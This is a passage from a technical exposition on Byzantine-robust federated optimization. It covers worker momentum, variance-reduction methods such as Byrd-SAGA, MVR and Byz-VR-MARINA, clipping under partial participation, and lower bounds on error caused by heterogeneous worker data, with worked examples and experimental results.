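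New workers' averages are also noisy at first. If a worker starts its average at its first gradient and uses $\beta=0.99$, that gradient still has a weight of 91% after ten gradients, and the variance of the average is 84% of that of a single gradient. A plain average of the ten would reduce it to 10%. Workers could start with a plain average and switch to momentum once they have enough gradients, but the server would still receive noisier messages from newcomers than from established workers, and attackers can pose as newcomers.

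Small samples can also contain a Byzantine majority by chance. If 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server picks five workers at random each round, attackers outnumber honest workers in about 6% of rounds. No aggregation rule can recover the honest average in those rounds. The server can limit the damage by clipping the update, but this again requires choosing a radius.

### Old gradients

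Even when every worker takes part in every round, the gradients in momentum have an average age of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ rounds, or 99 rounds for $\beta=0.99$. The theorem uses small steps so that old gradients stay nearly correct. But a worker that is $d$ rounds late computes its gradient at an older model than the others, so the true gradients no longer cancel when we subtract one honest momentum from another. The difference can be as large as $L$ times the distance the model moved in those $d$ rounds, and attackers can hide in it just as they hide in noise.

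Fixing the length of each step helps control how far the model moves between rounds. According to *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Yang, Shi and Li (2024) analysed worker momentum with a *normalized* update, where the server divides the aggregate by its length. Bolatov and colleagues (2026) extended this to workers with different data and to $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth losses, whose gradients may change faster where they are larger. Such losses may have no single constant $L$ that bounds how fast the gradient changes, so a long step could make the old gradients useless. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* uses error correction as another way to carry information from one round to the next.

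It is also possible to cancel most of the lag. In one variant of Byzantine-robust Muon, the workers compute their gradients at a point ahead of the current model,

$$\bar x_t=x_{t-1}+\frac1\alpha(x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

The running average of these points is exactly the current model $x_t$. If the gradient is a linear function of the model, as it is for a parabola, the average of the gradients at these points is the gradient at $x_t$ plus noise, with no lag. For other losses, the remaining lag depends on how quickly the curvature changes. In a test on a quadratic loss, using these points lowered the final size of the gradient from 18.2 to 9.1 without attackers and from 19.2 to 13.8 with 20% Byzantine workers.

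Karimireddy and colleagues correct the lag with *momentum-based variance reduction*, which improves the dependence on the number of rounds from $T^{-1/2}$ to $T^{-2/3}$.

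## Variance reduction

Worker momentum reduces noise by averaging, so it needs many old gradients and a $\beta$ that moves closer to 1 as the training run gets longer. In variance reduction, a worker instead subtracts one gradient from another that contains nearly the same noise, so most of the noise cancels.

### Subtracting a gradient with the same noise

Suppose a worker holds $J$ data points and its loss is the average of their losses, $f(x)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^J f_j(x)$. The gradient of one randomly drawn data point is noisy even at the minimum, because there the individual gradients add up to zero without each being zero. Now let $y$ be an earlier model at which the worker knows the full gradient $\nabla f(y)$. It can send

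$$g=\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f_j(y)+\nabla f(y).$$

This averages to $\nabla f(x)$ over $j$, so the estimate is still unbiased. Only the difference of the first two terms is random. If every $f_j$ is $L$-smooth, the estimate's variance is at most $L^2\|x-y\|^2$, which goes to zero as $x$ and $y$ approach each other.

Suppose two data points have gradients $x-3$ and $3x+3$. Their average is $2x$, so the minimum is at 0, and near it a single gradient has a variance of about 9. The difference between the gradients at models $x$ and $y$ is $x-y$ for the first data point and $3(x-y)$ for the second. The variance of this difference across the two data points is $(x-y)^2$, so it falls from 1 to 0.0001 as the distance between the models falls from 1 to 0.01.

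The same subtraction defeats the attack from the impossibility proof. In the 300-worker example, let every worker in the all-honest problem hold the same 50 data points, one with the rare gradient $x-7.07$ and 49 with the ordinary gradient $x$. The two gradients differ by a constant, so subtracting the gradient at $y$ from the gradient at $x$ gives $x-y$ for all 50 points. Every worker then sends exactly $x-0.141$, the true gradient. In the attacked problem, the 264 honest workers send exactly $x$, so the median is correct in both problems.

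Theorem II assumes that the algorithm is permutation-invariant and that fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ enters the honest gradients in every round. It does not apply to a method that violates either assumption. When datasets are finite, workers can eliminate this noise without memory by computing their full gradients in every round. Variance reduction achieves similar accuracy with far less computation.

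### A table of gradients on every worker

Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, combined SAGA, an established variance-reduction method, with the geometric median. In their method, Byrd-SAGA, each worker $i$ stores one gradient for every data point it holds. Let $\phi_{i,j}$ be the model at which it last computed the gradient of data point $j$. After one full pass to fill the table, each round runs as follows:

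1. The worker draws a data point $j$ and computes its gradient at the current model $x$.
2. It subtracts the stored gradient for $j$, adds the average of the whole table, and sends the result:
$$g_i=\nabla f_{i,j}(x)-\nabla f_{i,j}(\phi_{i,j})+\frac1J\sum_{l=1}^J\nabla f_{i,l}(\phi_{i,l}).$$
3. It replaces the stored gradient for $j$ with the new one.
4. The server takes the geometric median of all messages and updates the model.

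Neither premise of the impossibility result holds for Byrd-SAGA. Each worker keeps its own table of gradients, and the noise disappears once all the stored gradients come from models close to the current one.

For strongly convex losses, Wu and colleagues bound the squared distance to the minimum that remains after a long run. With $C=(2-2\delta)/(1-2\delta)$ and an exact geometric median, the two bounds are

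$$\frac{4C^2}{\mu^2}(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)\ \text{ for plain SGD},\qquad \frac{10C^2}{\mu^2}\,\zeta^2\ \text{ for Byrd-SAGA}.$$

The second bound has no noise term, but its constant in front of $\zeta^2$ is larger, so it is lower than the first only if $\sigma^2>1.5\,\zeta^2$. Some heterogeneity remains even if a server splits one dataset at random among the workers, because their full gradients still differ slightly, with $\zeta^2$ proportional to $1/J$. The error goes to zero only if every honest worker has the same data.

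Wu and colleagues tested both cases by training logistic regression on IJCNN1, a dataset of 49,990 examples, with 50 honest and 20 Byzantine workers. When the data was split among the workers, the variance of the honest messages was on the order of $10^{-1}$ for SGD, $10^{-2}$ for SGD with batches of 50, and $10^{-3}$ for Byrd-SAGA, and methods with lower variance reached lower final losses. When every honest worker had the whole dataset, Byrd-SAGA's error vanished, while both versions of SGD stopped improving at about the same level as with split data.

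They also trained a small neural network on MNIST's handwritten digits for 15,000 rounds. The table shows its accuracy in percent when the geometric median is used for aggregation. In the Gaussian attack, Byzantine workers send the honest mean plus random noise. In the sign-flipping attack, they send −3 times the honest mean. In the zero-gradient attack, they send −2.5 times the honest mean, which makes all the messages sum to zero.

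| Attack | SGD | SGD, batches of 50 | Byrd-SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Gaussian | 92.5 | 98.0 | 96.4 |
| Sign-flipping | 0.03 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| Zero-gradient | 26.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |

Large batches did better than Byrd-SAGA in three of the four rows, but they required 50 times as many gradients per round. Without attackers, plain SGD lost 4.7 points when the geometric median replaced the average, while Byrd-SAGA lost only 0.2, so reducing noise also reduces the loss from using a robust rule. None of these attacks was the subtle kind that stays within the noise of honest workers' gradients.

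Memory is the main practical obstacle. A worker with 2,000 images and a network of 11 million parameters would have to store 22 billion numbers, or 88 gigabytes. Logistic regression avoids this because each data point's gradient is a known vector times a single number, so the worker needs to store only that number.

The proven convergence is also slow. With 1,000 data points per worker, $L/\mu=10$ and 20 attackers among 70 workers, the theorem guarantees that the error falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every six billion rounds. SAGA on a single machine needs on the order of a thousand rounds for the same reduction. Gorbunov and colleagues attribute the gap to the analysis of SAGA, which depends on unbiased estimates, whereas the geometric median and all other known robust rules are generally biased.

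### Momentum with a correction

Momentum-based variance reduction (MVR) needs no table and no finite dataset. Cutkosky and Orabona, and independently Tran-Dinh and colleagues, had developed it for ordinary training before Karimireddy and colleagues combined it with robust aggregation. Let $g_{i,t}(x)$ be the gradient that worker $i$ computes at model $x$ with its mini-batch of round $t$. It sends

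$$d_{i,t}=g_{i,t}(x_{t-1})+(1-\alpha)\big(d_{i,t-1}-g_{i,t}(x_{t-2})\big),$$

where $\alpha=1-\beta$ as before. Rearranged, this is

$$d_{i,t}=\underbrace{\alpha\,g_{i,t}(x_{t-1})+(1-\alpha)\,d_{i,t-1}}_{\text{ordinary momentum}}+(1-\alpha)\big(g_{i,t}(x_{t-1})-g_{i,t}(x_{t-2})\big).$$

The last term estimates how much the gradient changed when the model moved, and so brings the old average up to date. Both gradients in it use the same mini-batch, so their noise nearly cancels. Two separate mini-batches would add noise of variance $2\sigma^2$ in every round.

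Let $\bar e_t$ be the difference between the average honest estimate and the true gradient. Its expected value is zero, so the lag of ordinary momentum is gone, and its size satisfies

$$\mathbb E\|\bar e_t\|^2\le(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\|\bar e_{t-1}\|^2+\frac{2\alpha^2\sigma^2}n+2L^2\,\mathbb E\|x_{t-1}-x_{t-2}\|^2 .$$

The error therefore settles at about $2\alpha\sigma^2/n$ plus $2L^2/\alpha$ times the squared length of a step. Steps have a length proportional to $\eta$, so $\alpha$ can be as small as a multiple of $L^2\eta^2$ before the second part becomes a problem. Ordinary momentum needs $\alpha=8L\eta$, which is much larger when steps are small. The bound on the average squared gradient then has the form $1/(\eta T)+\eta^2$ instead of $1/(\eta T)+\eta$. The best step size is of order $T^{-1/3}$, and the result (Theorem VII) is

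$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|^2\ \lesssim\ \bigg(\frac{L\sigma\sqrt{c\delta+1/n}}{T}\bigg)^{2/3}.$$

MVR needs about 32 times as many rounds to lower this bound by a factor of ten, while worker momentum needs 100 times as many. Without attackers, MVR's rate matches a lower bound that Arjevani and colleagues proved in 2019.

The faster rate requires a stronger assumption than smoothness of the average loss. The gradients on the same mini-batch must also satisfy $\mathbb E\|g_{i,t}(x)-g_{i,t}(y)\|^2\le L^2\|x-y\|^2$, since otherwise their difference could stay noisy even for two nearly identical models. Each worker must compute two gradients per round and store both its estimate and the previous model. The proof also uses a first batch of $T$ samples, though Karimireddy and colleagues note that changing the step size and momentum over time would avoid this. The 2021 paper's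 experiments tested only ordinary momentum, so they don't show how MVR performs under attack.

MVR drops the premise of permutation invariance, because every worker corrects its own estimate. If all workers instead corrected one shared estimate, honest messages would differ by only about $\alpha\sigma$ when steps are short, but attackers could still push the estimate by about $\sqrt{c\delta}\,\alpha\sigma$ in the same direction every round. Each push would persist in the estimate for $1/\alpha$ rounds, so together they would add up to $\sqrt{c\delta}\,\sigma$, the same bias that attackers can cause without momentum.

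### Double momentum

Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, use the same correction but also average the models. Their method adapts µ²-SGD, which Levy had introduced in 2023. The server keeps a sequence of models $w_t$ that it updates with the robust aggregate, and asks for gradients at a weighted average of them:

$$x_t=\frac{\sum_{k\le t}k\,w_k}{\sum_{k\le t}k}.$$

The workers send MVR estimates with $\alpha=1/t$, so each estimate takes the whole history into account.

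If all models stay in a region of diameter $D$, the average moves by at most $2D/(t-1)$ in round $t$, however far $w_t$ moves. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error of one worker's estimate, $\xi_t$ the noise of its new gradient, and $Z_t$ the noise in the difference between its gradients at $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$. Multiplying the update by $t$ gives

$$t\,\varepsilon_t=(t-1)\,\varepsilon_{t-1}+\xi_t+(t-1)Z_t .$$

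$Z_t$ is proportional to the distance between the two averages, so $(t-1)Z_t$ stays bounded. Each round therefore adds a limited amount of variance, say $\tilde\sigma^2$, to $t\,\varepsilon_t$. After $t$ rounds its variance is at most $t\tilde\sigma^2$, and dividing by $t^2$ gives

$$\mathbb E\|\varepsilon_t\|^2\le\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}t .$$

Ordinary momentum tuned for $T$ rounds reduces the variance by a factor of about $\sqrt T$. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, ordinary momentum has reduced the variance by a factor of 100 and double momentum by a factor of 10,000.

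For convex losses and identical data, the excess loss falls as $T^{-1/2}$, which Dahan and Levy describe as optimal. The method is also easier to tune than worker momentum, because its step size depends only on the smoothness $L$ and the number of rounds, while momentum's parameters also depend on $\sigma$ and the quality of the aggregator. The range of step sizes that achieve the optimal order grows as $\sqrt T$, compared with a constant range for momentum. These guarantees do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

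Dahan and Levy compared double momentum with worker momentum on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same data distribution for every worker. Double momentum did better under severe attacks, when nearly half of the workers were Byzantine, and it was less sensitive to the step size. Worker momentum converged faster when only 4 of 17 workers were Byzantine and trained on wrong labels, because double momentum takes very conservative steps. The theorem does not apply to double momentum or MVR because every worker keeps its own estimate in both methods.

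### One estimate for all workers

Byz-VR-MARINA, by Gorbunov and colleagues, does use a shared estimate, so it must deal with the accumulation of bias in another way. The published algorithm keeps only two vectors from round to round, the model $x^k$ and a gradient estimate $g^k$, and both are the same for everyone. In each round:

1. The server draws a coin that comes up heads with a small probability $q$, and sends the result and $g^k$ to all workers.
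2. Every worker computes the new model $x^{k+1}=x^k-\gamma g^k$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
3. On heads, each honest worker sends its full gradient $\nabla f_i(x^{k+1})$.
4. On tails, it draws $b$ data points, computes their average gradient at both $x^{k+1}$ and $x^k$, and sends $g^k$ plus the difference.
5. The server applies a robust rule to the messages, and the result is $g^{k+1}$.

No step uses a worker's history, so the server treats all workers alike. The method instead removes the persistent noise that the impossibility result assumes, which requires both rounds of gradient differences and rounds of full gradients. The differences have little noise, but they only describe how the gradient changes, so with them alone, errors in $g^k$ would persist indefinitely. When honest workers have identical data, their full gradients agree, and a robust rule returns that shared gradient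 exactly, which removes all earlier errors.

Between two full passes, attackers can still add a bias in the same direction each round. The bias is proportional to the length of the model's last step. Over about $1/q$ rounds, it can increase the squared error by a factor of $1/q^2$, while independent noise increases it only by $1/q$. Both factors limit the step size in the theorem. With identical data and a small enough step, the expected squared gradient after $T$ rounds is at most $2\Phi_0/(\gamma T)$, where $\Phi_0$ is the initial excess loss if training starts from the exact gradient. If the loss also satisfies $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\ge2\mu(f(x)-f^\star)$, a condition weaker than strong convexity, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

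A large batch of fixed size cannot replace the full pass when the dataset is much larger than the batch. If workers average $B$ samples when the coin lands heads, the attackers can reuse the construction from the impossibility proof, making the rare gradient $B$ times less frequent. The differences have no noise on that construction's parabolas, so they provide no information, and the argument gives a floor of $\delta\sigma^2/(96B\mu)$. This is consistent with Tupitsa and colleagues, who state the original limit for permutation-invariant algorithms with a fixed batch size.

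Because variance reduction does not depend on any worker's past messages, it also avoids the impossibility result when the set of Byzantine workers changes from round to round, if all honest workers have the same data. Gorbunov and colleagues assume a fixed set, but each step of the argument requires only an honest majority in the current round. Methods with per-worker memory do not have this advantage.

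The main experiment with Byz-VR-MARINA used logistic regression on a9a, a standard binary classification dataset, with four honest workers and one Byzantine worker. All five workers had the full dataset, and the server applied the coordinate-wise median after bucketing. Under label-flipping, bit-flipping and both time-coupled attacks, the error of Byz-VR-MARINA kept shrinking by a roughly constant factor per round. Neither SGD nor worker momentum achieved this. The problem was small and convex, and the comparison left out Byrd-SAGA because of that method's memory requirements.

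### Compressing the differences

Small differences also allow workers to send less data. A common method, RandK, sends $K$ randomly chosen coordinates out of $d$ and multiplies them by $d/K$ so that the message is correct on average. Sending a tenth of the coordinates adds noise with a variance of nine times the squared length of the vector. This noise shrinks as the model's steps get smaller if workers send differences, but it can remain large if they send raw gradients, which makes attackers harder to detect. The server can also exclude any worker that sends more than $K$ coordinates.

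In a second set of runs on a9a, workers sent 10% of the coordinates, and Byz-VR-MARINA still converged linearly. BROADCAST, an earlier method by Zhu and Ling, combined compression with gradient tables, but its theory allows almost no compression. Gorbunov and colleagues calculate that for $L/\mu=1000$ the relative variance of the compression error can be at most about $10^{-7}$, compared with 9 in the example above.

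### Comparing the rates

The table lists the proven rates when all honest workers have the same data.

| Method | Assumptions on the loss | Error after $T$ rounds | Stored by each worker besides the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker momentum | smooth | squared gradient, $T^{-1/2}$ | one average |
| MVR | smooth on the same mini-batch | squared gradient, $T^{-2/3}$ | one estimate, previous model |
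| Double momentum | convex, bounded region, smooth for each sample | excess loss, $T^{-1/2}$ | one estimate, previous model |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | smooth, finite data, low-noise differences | squared gradient, $T^{-1}$ | previous model |
| Byrd-SAGA | strongly convex, finite data | squared distance, exponential | one gradient per data point |

A faster rate does not always mean fewer rounds. Gorbunov and colleagues give formulas, omitting numerical constants, for the number of rounds needed to reach a given squared gradient. The next table applies them to 25 workers that share 2,000 data points and use batches of 32, with $\delta=0.2$ and with $\sigma$, $c$ and the smoothness constants set to 1.

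| Target squared gradient | Worker momentum | MVR | Byz-VR-MARINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 175 | 187 | 595 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 760,000 | 97,000 | 59,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 7.5 billion | 88 million | 5.9 million |

Variance reduction makes a large difference only at high accuracy. It also requires more computation per round. Each worker computes 64 gradients for MVR and about 95 on average for Byz-VR-MARINA, including a full pass roughly every 62 rounds, compared with 32 for worker momentum. If the shared dataset had 50,000 points instead of 2,000, the last column would be 21 times as large, and Byz-VR-MARINA would need more rounds than worker momentum for a target of $10^{-4}$ and more than MVR even for $10^{-6}$.

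All these methods have an error floor when workers have different data. For non-convex losses, the floor in the bound for Byz-VR-MARINA is proportional to $c\delta\zeta^2/q$. With a full pass every 62 rounds, this is larger by a factor of 62 than the floor for worker momentum, which is of order $c\delta\zeta^2$. A team whose workers hold very different data may therefore get a worse guarantee from Byz-VR-MARINA, even though its rate is faster.

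### Clipping differences when few workers take part

When a server samples five workers per round and 20% of all workers are Byzantine, about 6% of rounds have a Byzantine majority. To clip raw gradients or momenta in those rounds, the server has to guess how large the norm of an honest message should be.

For gradient differences it has a much better guide. If the loss of every data point is $L$-smooth, an honest difference is never longer than

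$$\lambda=L\,\|x^{k+1}-x^k\|,$$

and the server knows exactly how far the model moved. It can shorten every difference to length $\lambda$ without changing a single honest one. Suppose it then combines them with a rule whose output is never longer than the longest message, such as Krum or the geometric median. Even if all five sampled workers are Byzantine, they can move the estimate by at most $\lambda$. The true gradient also changes by at most $\lambda$, so the error grows by at most $2\lambda$ in that round.

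For example, suppose $L=1$ and each step has length 0.001. If a full pass occurs every 62 rounds on average, about four rounds between passes have a Byzantine majority, and together they add at most 0.008 to the error. Steps get shorter near a solution, which reduces both the radius and the possible damage.

*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, Grigorii Malinovskii's 2026 dissertation, proves that clipping gradient differences makes it possible to combine Byzantine robustness with partial participation. The method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, extends Byz-VR-MARINA, which needs no record of a worker's earlier gradients and therefore suits phones that join only once.

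Full-gradient rounds still need an honest majority, because full gradients do not become short when the model moves little. The server can sample more workers in those rounds. With 100 workers drawn from a large population that is 20% Byzantine, the chance that at least half are Byzantine is below one in a billion. Nobody knows the constant $L$ exactly for a neural network. If the server sets it too low, it also shortens honest differences, and if it sets it too high, attackers can send proportionally longer ones. The dissertation also analyses versions without full passes, so phones would not have to process all their data at once.

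## Why differing data set a limit that no algorithm escapes

Worker momentum and variance reduction stop attackers from hiding in gradient noise. Attackers can also hide in the differences between the honest workers' data, and a server that knows only an upper limit $\zeta^2$ on those differences cannot prevent it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this in Theorem III of the bucketing paper. For every algorithm, with or without memory, there are $\mu$-strongly convex losses with heterogeneity at most $\zeta^2$, and at most $\delta n$ Byzantine workers, such that the output $x$ satisfies

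$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-f(x^\star)\ \ge\ \text{constant}\cdot\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

### Ten workers, one of them unusual

In one example, ten workers have no gradient noise and $\mu=\zeta=1$. Nine of them have the loss $x^2/2$ and send the gradient $x$. The tenth sends $x-3.33$, the gradient of $(x-3.33)^2/2$.

Suppose the tenth worker is honest. The average gradient is then $x-0.333$, so the minimum is at 0.333. Nine gradients differ from the average by 0.333 and one differs by 3, which gives a heterogeneity of $(9\times0.111+9)/10=1$, exactly the permitted amount.

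Now suppose the tenth worker is Byzantine and has invented its loss. The honest workers agree perfectly, and the minimum lies at 0.

The server receives the same messages from the same workers in both cases, so it has to return the same model. The midpoint, 0.167, has an excess loss of $0.167^2/2=0.0139$ in both cases, and any other model does worse in one of them.

| What the server does | Model | Excess loss if the tenth worker is honest | Excess loss if it is Byzantine |
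|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum or geometric median | 0 | 0.0556 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.333 | 0 | 0.0556 |
| Choose 0 or 0.333 by coin flip | either | 0.0278 on average | 0.0278 on average |
| Centered clipping with $\tau=1.5$ | 0.167 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |

Keeping records of each worker does not help. In the 300-worker example, the server could use records to identify the attackers because honest noise would have spread the rare gradients over all the workers. Here, an honest tenth worker would also send an unusual gradient in every round because its data stay the same, so more rounds give the server no new evidence. Worker momentum leaves the gap between the tenth message and the others at 3.33 for any $\beta$.

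Second derivatives or unlimited computing time would not remove the limit, because the proof already assumes that the algorithm has access to every worker's complete loss function. A cryptographic proof that each worker computed its gradient correctly would not help either, because the Byzantine worker does compute its gradient correctly, but on false data.

The limit remains even if the server knows that exactly one worker is Byzantine. This rules out the case where all ten are honest, but the Byzantine worker could be one of the nine that agree. If the tenth worker's loss is $(x-3.18)^2/2$ and only eight of the others are honest, the heterogeneity is again 1 and the minimum is at 0.354. If the tenth worker is Byzantine, the minimum is still at 0. The unavoidable error rises slightly, to 0.0156.

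### The general bound

The proof of Theorem III uses the same pair of cases for any number of workers. A group of $\delta n$ workers holds $\frac\mu2x^2-\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt\delta}x$ and the rest hold $\frac\mu2x^2$. The minimum is at $\zeta\sqrt\delta/\mu$ if the group is honest and at 0 if it is Byzantine. At the midpoint the excess loss is $\delta\zeta^2/8\mu$ and the squared gradient is $\delta\zeta^2/4$. (The appendix prints $\delta\zeta^2/4\mu$ for the excess loss, because it leaves out the factor ½ in the parabola. The order of the bound is unaffected.)

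The floor depends on the fraction $\delta$ of unusual workers rather than their number, so a thousand workers with a hundred unusual ones have the same floor as ten workers with one. The bound that Karimireddy and colleagues prove for worker momentum with any robust aggregator settles at $c\delta\zeta^2$, up to a numerical factor. This matches the floor except for the constant, so a better algorithm could improve only that constant.

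Honest workers with unusual data lose the most. If the tenth worker is a hospital that treats a rare disease, the median discards what the model could have learned from its patients. A server that gives weight to such hospitals' updates must give equal weight to those of an attacker posing as one.

### The noise limit and the heterogeneity limit compared

The 2021 theorem on permutation-invariant algorithms and Theorem III give lower bounds of the same form, $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ and $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$, and both proofs use a pair of parabolas that the server cannot tell apart. But the two bounds need different remedies.

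| | Noise limit | Heterogeneity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | random sampling by each honest worker | different data on different honest workers |
| Algorithms it binds | permutation-invariant ones, if the noise persists | all |
| Does memory of each worker help? | yes, if identities persist | no |
| Do larger batches help? | yes, they lower $\sigma^2$ | no, $\zeta^2$ stays the same |
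| What removes the floor | worker momentum or variance reduction | more structure in the data |

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) make the same distinction in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* by looking at what algorithms can achieve. With exact gradients and heterogeneous data, plain gradient descent with a good robust rule reaches the smallest possible error, up to a constant, without knowing which worker sent which gradient. They find this surprising because the server does need to know this when gradients are noisy and data are identical.

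Later papers often fail to distinguish the two limits clearly. *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, for example, links the 2021 bounds to heterogeneous data. In their abstract, Ruan and colleagues call both error floors "unavoidable" and add in the same sentence that momentum reduces the one from noise. Such descriptions could lead a team whose workers all share one dataset to think that a median on raw gradients is enough, or a team whose workers hold very different data to expect momentum to remove the whole error.

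### Heterogeneity that grows with the gradient

A single number $\zeta^2$ often describes the differences between honest workers poorly. Suppose two workers have the losses $\frac12x^2$ and $\frac32x^2$. Their gradients are $x$ and $3x$, and each differs from the average $2x$ by $|x|$. Far from the minimum, this difference exceeds any fixed $\zeta$, even though both losses are minimized at $x=0$.

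The condition called *$(G,B)$-dissimilarity* allows for this:

$$\frac1{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal G}\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\ \le\ G^2+B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\quad\text{for all }x .$$

When $B=0$, the new definition reduces to the old one with $\zeta=G$. The two workers above satisfy the new definition with $G=0$ and $B^2=\frac14$, since $x^2=\frac14(2x)^2$. Roughly, $G$ measures how far apart the workers' minima are, and $B$ measures how much their gradients differ in scale.

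The constants $B^2$ and $G^2$ are not unique. If the second worker's minimum moves from 0 to 1, the losses satisfy the condition with $B^2=\frac12$ and $G^2=1.125$, and also with $B^2=1$ and $G^2=0.75$. The squared disagreement at the joint minimum is 0.5625, so $G^2$ cannot be smaller than that.

### Error floors with and without momentum

Ruan and colleagues analyse the basic training loop and worker momentum under this condition, with any $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule. The floors in their bounds are as follows, with numerical constants omitted.

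| Error measure | Without momentum | With worker momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient, smooth losses | $\dfrac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}$ | $\dfrac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$ |
| Excess loss, if also $\|\nabla f\|^2\ge2\mu(f-f^\star)$ | $\dfrac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}$ | $\dfrac{\kappa G^2}{\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}$ |

(One displayed formula in the paper swaps $G$ and $B$ in the floors with momentum. The theorems have them as above.) Momentum does not speed up convergence to the floor. With or without momentum, the rest of the error falls as $1/\sqrt T$ for smooth losses and as $1/T$ under the extra condition.

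The denominator has a simple explanation. Suppose the workers compute exact gradients, and let $e$ be the error of the aggregation rule. Robustness and dissimilarity together give

$$\|e\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

The server moves along $\nabla f(x)+e$. As long as $e$ is shorter than the gradient, this direction still leads downhill. The attackers can stop all progress once the error may be as long as the gradient, which happens when

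$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

If $\kappa B^2$ reaches 1, the bound allows Byzantine workers to cancel the gradient at any distance from the minimum. With $\kappa=0.1$, $G^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, the floor without momentum is 0.625 for $B^2=2$ and 2.5 for $B^2=8$. Momentum lowers these values to 0.125 and 0.5, respectively.

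The constants in the proofs make momentum look less attractive. For $B=0$ and small steps, the detailed bound settles near $\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)$ without momentum and at $56\kappa G^2$ with it. By these bounds, momentum lowers the floor only if $\sigma^2$ is more than 55 times $G^2$. The theorem with momentum also requires $\kappa B^2<1/56$, while the one without it allows values close to 1. Ruan and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants, and their experiments give no sign that momentum makes heterogeneity 56 times more harmful.

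### Lower bounds that involve one particular rule

Ruan and colleagues also prove that no better analysis can remove either term in their floors. Their construction has two honest workers and no attackers, so the harm comes from the aggregation rule, which returns the average of the two gradients minus $\sqrt\kappa$ times half the distance between them. Half that distance is the standard deviation of the two gradients, so the rule makes the largest error that $(f,\kappa)$-robustness allows, always in the same direction.

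When the workers' data differ, their losses might be $\frac12x^2+x$ and $\frac12x^2-x$, whose average has its minimum at 0. The gradients are $x+1$ and $x-1$, so the rule returns $x-\sqrt\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.1$, the model settles at $x=0.316$, where the squared gradient of the average loss is 0.1, or $\kappa G^2$. Momentum doesn't change this, because the two running averages of the gradients stay just as far apart.

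For noise, let both workers hold $\frac12x^2$ and send $x+1$ or $x-1$ by independent coin flips. The gradients differ in half of the rounds, so the rule's average output is $x-\sqrt\kappa/2$, and the model hovers around 0.158. With worker momentum and $\beta=0.99$, the two messages lie much closer together, and the bias shrinks to about 0.013. (These are simplified cases with $B=0$. The published constructions cover every $B$ with $\kappa B^2<1$.)

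These lower bounds are a weaker result than Theorem III, which shows that every algorithm fails on some problem. Ruan and colleagues prove that gradient steps with *some* $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule fail on some problem. A plain average solves both of the examples above exactly. Their result therefore limits what anyone can prove from $\kappa$ alone, and a particular rule may do better than its $\kappa$ suggests.

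There is one case in which the two kinds of bound meet. In a second paper of 2023, *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues proved a floor for every algorithm under $(G,B)$-dissimilarity. As Gaucher and colleagues restate it, the excess loss is at least

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\delta}.$$

The smallest possible $\kappa$ for any rule is $\delta/(1-2\delta)$. Substituting this value into $\kappa/(1-\kappa B^2)$ gives exactly the second fraction, so a rule with this $\kappa$ would be optimal up to a constant. The dependence on $\kappa$ matters for all rules with a larger $\kappa$.

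### Experiments with 17 workers

Ruan and colleagues tested whether noise and heterogeneity affect training as the bounds suggest. They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 200 units on MNIST, using 17 workers and four rules: MultiKrum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. They varied the noise by using batches of 1 or 64 images. A parameter $\alpha$ controlled how unevenly they divided the digits among workers. At $\alpha=0.1$ most workers hold only a few digits, and at $\alpha=10$ all workers hold a similar mixture. The baseline was training with momentum and a plain average over the honest workers, which a real server could not compute.

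| Setting | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very different data, batches of 64 | none | momentum makes almost no difference, and both versions fall short of the baseline |
| Similar data, batches of 1 | none | without momentum much worse than the baseline, with momentum about equal to it |
| Very different data, batches of 1 | none, or 4 of 17 | momentum always helps, but a gap to the baseline remains |

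This pattern matches the theory. However, the two runs that separate noise from heterogeneity had no attackers, so they measure the error that a robust rule introduces when all workers are honest. As in the earlier example with zeros and ones, a rule that tolerates 4 attackers among 17 workers must return 0 if 13 send 0 and 4 send 1. If all 17 are honest, its squared error is then $4/13\approx0.31$ times the variance of their values. Ruan and colleagues credit this trade-off between robustness and accuracy to Yang, Shi and Li (2025).

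The runs with attackers combined high noise with high heterogeneity. The attacks were label-flipping, sign-flipping and a version of "A Little Is Enough" that tried six strengths in each round and used the most damaging one. The remaining gap is consistent with the heterogeneity floor, but momentum with $\beta=0.9$ still leaves a nineteenth of the noise variance, so some of the gap may come from noise.

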